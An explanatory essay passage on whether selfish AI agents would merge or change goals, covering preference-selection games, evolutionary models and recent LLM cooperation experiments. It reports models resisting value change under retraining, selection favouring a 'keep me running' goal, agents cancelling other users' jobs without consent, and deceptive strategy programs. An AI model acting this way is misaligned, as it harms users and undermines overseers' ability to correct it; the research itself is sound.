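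The owners of AI agents could start such a race. Hadfield and Koh suggest that economists study a "preference selection game", in which people choose their AI agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. Someone who wants a tough negotiator can already hire one, but only from the range of temperaments that people have. A designer can set an AI's preferences much more freely. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom that destroys the gains the agents were supposed to divide.

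Some tough goals prevent this. Suppose an agent accepts any split that gives it at least $50 and refuses anything less. It divides the money evenly with agents like itself and with flexible agents, but an agent that insists on $80 gets nothing from it. If more than three eighths of the population have this goal and the rest are flexible, a newcomer that insists on $80 averages less than the $50 everyone else gets. This works only as long as agents agree about what is fair. If B thinks its larger resources entitle it to $60, and A will not take less than $50, they both get nothing.

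### Managers who sell too much

Companies face a similar problem when they decide how to reward managers. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners who write incentive contracts for their managers before the managers compete with those of a rival firm.

Suppose two firms each decide how much to produce, and every unit earns a profit of 30 minus the total number of units that both firms make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100. Now one owner changes its manager's goal, so that the manager values every unit sold at 6 more than the profit it brings in. That manager makes 14 units. The rival can see that the market is filling up and cuts its own output to 8, so the more aggressive firm earns 112 and the rival 64. The other owner has the same option:

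| | Rival's manager wants profit | Rival's manager also wants sales |
|---|---|---|
| Manager wants profit | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| Manager also wants sales | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma over which goals to give their managers. Whatever the other does, each owner does better by making its manager more aggressive, and each ends up with 72. Neither could then gain by changing the 6 to another number.

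The same contest can make a merger more attractive. A merged firm would make 15 units and earn 225, or 112.5 for each owner. Each owner would gain 12.5 by merging if both managers wanted only profit, but 40.5 after the contest in aggressive goals. Competing to be tougher also lowers what selfish agents would each get without a deal, so each has more reason to give up its goal, unless the competition has also made negotiation impossible.

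Visible goals do not always become more aggressive. Fershtman and Judd found that they become milder when firms with different products compete on price. Suppose each firm's sales equal 30 units, minus twice its own profit per unit, plus its rival's profit per unit. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 200. An owner does better with a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, because the rival then keeps its own price higher too. If both owners choose the best such goals, each firm earns about 208. The direction depends on how the rival reacts. When firms choose quantities instead of prices, a tough goal is more profitable because the rival responds by producing less.

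### What happens when agents can see each other's goals?

Economists have asked more generally which goals would spread in a population. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered an approach in 1992 in which agents act on whatever goals they have, but goals become more or less common according to a separate material payoff, such as the resources their holders win. An agent that aims directly at the material payoff may win less of it than one with other aims, like Parfit's stranded man.

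In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost all games that fit their assumptions, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some amount of the distortion benefits the player. Selection therefore does not lead the population to pure selfishness.

The shared pool from the discussion of partial rewrites shows why. Each unit that A or B takes from it is worth 12 points minus the total they take, so two selfish agents take 4 units each and get 16 points each. Suppose A becomes slightly spiteful and counts each point for B as a loss of 0.1. A now wants to take a little more, which would lose it about 0.04 points if B went on taking 4 units. But B sees the change and takes only 3.87, and A ends up with about 16.5 points. A small change to A's goals barely lowers its score if B's move stays the same, but B's response can raise that score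 by much more.

The distortion can be altruism or spite, depending on the game, so the theorem does not identify which goal wins. A distortion that helps one agent may also ruin both if they share it. If only A counts B's points as losses at full value, A takes 6 units, B cuts back to 3, and A gets 18 points. If both do this, they take 6 units each and get nothing.

Most of the proof also assumes that agents can see each other's goals perfectly. If B could not see A's goal, B would take 4 units whatever A wanted, and A would only lose by being spiteful. Heifetz and colleagues constructed an example in which agents see goals with some error and selfishness still does not take over. But Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if goals are private and agents meet at random, agents in a stable population act as selfish agents would, each choosing the best material response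 to what the others do. Agents who care about others are not treated any better if nobody can detect that concern, so they become less common.

There is an important exception. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, kept goals private but let agents meet their own kind more often than chance would suggest, as relatives and neighbours do. They measured this with an index that is 0 if agents meet at random and 1 if they meet only agents like themselves. In their model, selection favours an agent that maximises

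(1 − k) × (its payoff given what its partner does) + k × (its payoff if its partner did the same as it does),

where k is equal to the index. At 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at 1 it always does what would be best for it if everyone acted the same way.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent cooperates whatever its partner does if k is above one half. Selection favours cooperation when the index is above the same threshold. Suppose the index is 0.6 and a few defectors appear in a population of cooperators. A defector meets another defector 60% of the time and gets 1. Otherwise it gets 5, so its average is 2.6. The cooperators get almost 3, so the defectors die out. With an index of 0.4, defectors would average 3.4 and spread.

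For copies of an AI that deal mainly with one another, the index would be close to 1, so selection could favour cooperation among them even if they couldn't read one another's code. The index would fall if they often met strangers that looked just like copies.

Agents might also raise the index themselves by choosing whom to deal with. Wang and Wu (2025) found in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* that when agents choose their partners, stable preferences can combine a liking for one's own kind with a concern for efficiency. That combination is close to what a group of mergeable agents would need, and it again gives members a reason to avoid outsiders.

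An agent may not need a new goal if it can bind itself to an action. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* extends an earlier model by letting agents commit to one fixed action. Goals that take account of others' payoffs are then no longer the only stable outcome. Such goals may regain their advantage if agents play many different games and complexity is penalised, because one goal can guide an agent in all of them, whereas commitments would require a separate rule for each game.

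### Would extreme competition erase the original goals?

Miller and colleagues argue that if competition is fierce enough, agents will give up almost everything they first wanted. One of them teaches this with a story in which Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, offers to free 70% of a starving city's inhabitants from the need to eat. He will choose those who injure themselves most. If mild injuries were enough to win, some of the losers would injure themselves slightly more to take the winners' places, so the injuries get worse until even the winners are close to death.

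In the corresponding model, AIs meet in random pairs each day, and what they win depends partly on how well their goals influence others. Each AI devotes a share p of its goal to this influence, for instance by caring about not betraying allies, and leaves 1 − p for everything else. Other things being equal, an AI with a p of 0.51 is a more attractive ally than one with 0.50. If both are barely surviving, the less attractive one dies. An AI with 0.52 then displaces the one with 0.51 in the same way, and so on until p is nearly 1.

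Miller and colleagues state four conditions for this outcome:

1. Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
2. An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
3. All the AIs have the same technology.
4. They do not coordinate to reduce the competition.

The last condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story. AIs that can show each other their goals could use the same ability to agree on a limit, such as a p of one half. Each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, perhaps by showing a changed goal to just one neighbour. Miller and colleagues leave open whether the AIs could enforce it, but enforcement becomes easier as AIs get better at verifying one another. A merger would end the competition among its members.

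The model also relies on very precise inspection. If no partner can tell a p of 0.95 from anything higher, an AI gains no allies by raising p further and can keep 5% of its goal for what it originally wanted. A paperclip maximiser could behave as competitively as any other AI by devoting everything to survival and making no paperclips until the competition was over. But this would not help against partners who inspect the goal itself and prefer an ally with no plans for paperclips.

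Miller and colleagues think that the original goal would probably keep some weight, because the AI would have bound itself early on to accept only changes that serve that goal. Under a strict reading of their conditions, such an AI would lose to a rival that gave up the last fraction of a percent of that weight. But if the conditions hold only roughly, even a tiny weight could matter, since one millionth of a galaxy with 100 billion stars is 100,000 stars.

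The survivors might all end up with nearly the same goal, although Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. A shared goal such as making paperclips would help them cooperate. Cooperation would undermine the fourth condition and might stop the convergence before it was complete. However, the goal best suited to survival might be "keep me running", which is not impersonal. Like A and B at the start, agents that all adopted it would have identically worded goals but want different outcomes, because each would want itself to keep running.

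The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that fierce competition destroys everything of value. In a 2025 talk (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*), he gave the example of plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which shrinks its advantage. Human kindness and anger at cheats also evolved under severe competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not.

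This is good evidence that competition can produce variety and cooperation, but weaker evidence that agents would keep their original goals, since today's plankton and people descend from whatever happened to survive. A selfish agent that wonders whether its present goal will last would be little reassured to learn that other attractive values will replace it.

### When would each kind of goal spread?

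Millidge lists several conditions that must hold for competition to select for cooperation. Agents must have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also have something to gain from trade, remember how others have behaved, and be able to catch cheaters.

These conditions are easiest to meet where agents deal mostly with copies, relatives or partners they have checked, so selection should favour loyalty to the group there. Conditional cooperation, Shulman's superorganisms and the models by Alger and Weibull and by Wang and Wu all support this prediction, through different mechanisms. Tough goals should spread where agents can see each other's goals but cannot make joint commitments, and where the best reply to pressure is to give way. If goals are hidden and strangers meet at random, ordinary selfishness should persist.

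An impersonal goal needs more favourable conditions. A loyal group could come close to one by admitting more and more members, until its weighted sum counted everyone with resources to contribute. But it would have reason to keep admitting them only while outsiders could still help or harm it. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any other agent from being more powerful than all of them combined. A group that was more powerful than all outsiders combined would gain nothing by giving weight to them, and agents with no resources would never have had anything to offer. Selection would favour a goal that counts these agents too only if some powerful partner insisted on it.

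## What do experiments with AI systems show?

The arguments so far are theoretical. There seems to be no published experiment in which AI agents could give up their own goals in order to merge. Researchers have tested some of the premises, such as whether one agent does better than several and whether copies treat each other differently from strangers.

Most of these experiments use large language models, and the "selfish goal" is usually a sentence in the prompt telling the model to maximise its own points. The results are therefore better evidence of how models reason about a selfish goal than of how strongly an agent would resist giving one up.

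### What a single agent gains

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings where the users competed for something scarce. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the jobs that Anthropic's Claude models completed, as a percentage of the best possible result.

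| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

The gap was smaller in a setting where four programmers each wanted a change added to shared software before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the possible value there, and single agents just over 92%.

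These gains resemble those that merging is supposed to bring, but most of the losses did not come from selfish conflict. In larger teams, many agents never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In a third setting, agents placed group orders for food or lodging, and one user had a special request. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it had not arrived when the agent committed to the order.

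In the computing setting, the GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference than in other runs of the same scenario, despite the victims' losses.

With simple remedies, teams often did as well as a single agent. At a simulated clinic, three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent. In the software setting, teams reached 97% when Paliskara and colleagues told every agent which changes mattered most and had a lead agent drop the least important one at the start. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead agent.

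Those agents shared a ranking of outcomes but remained separate, much like parties that merge by adopting a shared goal while keeping their old bodies. However, the experimenters supplied the ranking and didn't need the agents' consent. A selfish agent might well have refused a ranking that put its own change last.

### Handing a decision to a common agent

The experiment closest to a merger between selfish agents is in *CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They told six language models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any further arrangement, the recent models defected almost every time.

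In one version of the experiment, the models could delegate their moves to a mediator. Each model proposed a public plan for how the mediator would act, depending on who delegated. The models voted on the plans and then decided whether to delegate.

For example, a plan for the prisoner's dilemma could be to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then as safe as a conditional rewrite.

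The next table shows the average results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with side payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

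The models mostly justified cooperation by their own scores, which suggests that agents with selfish instructions will bind themselves when doing so benefits them. But the oldest model, GPT-4o, sometimes identified delegating as its best option and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

A merger would require much more of an agent than using the mediator did. The mediator controlled one move in one game, and the player kept its goal throughout. The mediator could not cheat, because the experimenters' software carried out the mediator's published plan. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested whether models would make a deal they could trust, but not how models would come to trust a deal.

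### Do copies treat each other as themselves?

An egoist that expects to be copied has a selfish reason to care about every copy it might become. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) studied how three models treat their copies and other agents. In the simulated world, each model pays 10 credits per round for its computing and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of work that pay different amounts to itself and to another model.

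A model might help a copy because it cares about the copy's success for its own sake. Or it might help because the copy shares its goals and will spend the credits on them. If their goals came apart, a model with the first motive would go on helping and one with the second would stop. Since both motives can produce the same generosity, Perrault and Wilder varied the circumstances:

- They called the other model a "continuation" in some runs and a "fork" in others, with otherwise identical descriptions. Neither would be more useful as a partner, so a difference in treatment points to concern for the other model itself.
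- They told the model in some runs that future partners would see its choices. Extra generosity in those runs points to a concern for reputation.
- They let the model give up tasks it liked, instead of credits, so that the other could have tasks it liked. Pleasant tasks are less useful than credits for pursuing a shared goal.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as credits for itself. But when it could earn the other model 10,000 extra credits by being shut down, it usually accepted shutdown for a continuation and almost never for a fork. It was also more generous with credits when its choices were public. Perrault and Wilder concluded that it cared about its continuation as an end in itself, but cooperated with more distant models mainly as a means to other ends. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, though it showed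 some concern for every kind of partner.

The egoist's choice in the copying example also depends on which copies it counts as its future self. But in this experiment, "continuation" and "fork" described the same thing. If swapping one word can change whether a model accepts being shut down, the model probably has no settled view of what it is.

Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, and making its choices public changed little. This looks more like general concern for others than loyalty to copies. Claude favoured its copies only when the prompt described a repeated test that would score models by their average credits. Given the same prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 mostly became greedier, even though copies could have done well in that test by helping each other.

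Perrault and Wilder present these results mainly as a demonstration of their method and warn that a different framing can change the models' behaviour dramatically. The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. GLM 5.3 mentioned that possibility in 19% of its responses even when the prompt did not.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether a model treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. They gave nine models a single prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was. They calculated that a selfish player who reasons this way should cooperate if the partner's choice is more than 50% likely to follow its own.

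Six of the models always defected at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Their reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the other player's welfare. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score because it tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own.

The models were much worse at judging whether a score was meaningful. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only two recognised it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An agent could exploit such models by claiming to be similar to them.

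### How much of their rewards must agents share?

If full merging is too demanding, agents could keep their selfish goals and add some weight on their partners' payoffs. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much weight is needed for full cooperation, using simpler agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent kept a share of its reward, and the others divided the rest equally. The "self-interest level" is the largest share that agents can keep and still cooperate fully. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) had worked out this measure for simple games.

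In one environment, seven agents picked apples from patches that never grew back once an agent had taken the last apple. The agents first learned to be selfish, and the experimenters then reduced the share of its own reward that each agent kept. The group collected about 295 apples when each agent kept 33% and 540 when each kept 29%. In a second environment, apples grew only if some agents left the harvest to clean a river, and the group did best when each agent kept 25% of its reward.

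All seven agents would have had exactly the same goal if each had kept a seventh of its own reward, or about 14%. An agent that keeps 29% passes on just under 12% to each of the others, so it gives another agent's reward about 0.4 times the weight of its own. In the river environment, that weight is 0.5. Both are below the 2/3 that the two-player dilemma required, so in these cases a partial rewrite of the agents' goals was enough. One agent in the river environment cleaned full-time, and its only reward was its share of the apples the others picked.

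Even with identical goals, though, seven agents in the apple patches collected less than a single agent did alone. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty separate learners have in coordinating. If more capable agents had the same difficulty, they would gain more by building one joint successor than by each adopting the same goal.

The experimenters chose the shares, so the agents never decided whether to accept them. Some methods leave more to the agents. In one, described in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), agents learn how to reward one another directly. But an agent can reward a partner without adopting a new goal. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) points out that agents whose goals do include others' rewards need to know what those rewards are. Selfish strangers would have a motive to misreport theirs.

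### Reading a partner's strategy

Conditional cooperation requires agents to predict what a partner will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Later models would probably do better. But the programs came from a public library, whereas an agent that wanted to cheat would write one designed to mislead.

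In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the agents could rewrite their programs between matches. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped.

The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among the three types, the population could settle on either the honest type or the deceptive one. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain score maximisers took over. Transparent code made cooperation possible in these games but did not guarantee it, as the theory of program equilibrium predicts.

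*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a tournament in which the strategies were short texts instead of programs. A language model read both players' texts to decide whether one player would split a sum of money with the other or keep it all. The best of the nine strategies was to share with exactly those who would share in return. It scored about 59 points, compared with 48 for always sharing and 40 for always keeping everything. The ranking depends on which strategies take part, and these nine could not change during play.

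In both studies, the strategy shown was certain to be the one that made the moves, but two agents negotiating a merger could not assume this.

### Premises that remain untested

The evidence is strongest for the benefits of cooperation. Agents that rank outcomes the same way often do better than agents that don't, and models instructed to be selfish usually accept binding arrangements that raise their scores. The evidence on copies is mixed, since the three models that Perrault and Wilder studied had different motives and changed their behaviour with the wording.

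There is less evidence on whether AI systems would give up a goal. In some experiments, language models that expected retraining behaved strategically to keep their values from changing. The closest experiments to adopting a goal for strategic reasons are those by Oesterheld and colleagues on surrogate goals, but the researchers installed the new concern rather than leaving the choice to the model. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent would accept a lasting change of goal because the deal served its present goal, or whether two neural networks could prove to each other that their goals had changed.

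Researchers could test the first of these directly. Perrault and Wilder suggest training models to value a fictitious currency. Two such models, each with the goal of getting the currency for itself, could then choose whether to be trained further towards a shared goal. Merging would earn each model more currency than staying separate in some runs, and less in others. Agents that applied the present-goal test would merge only when it earned them more, whereas agents that protected their goals regardless of the consequences would never merge.
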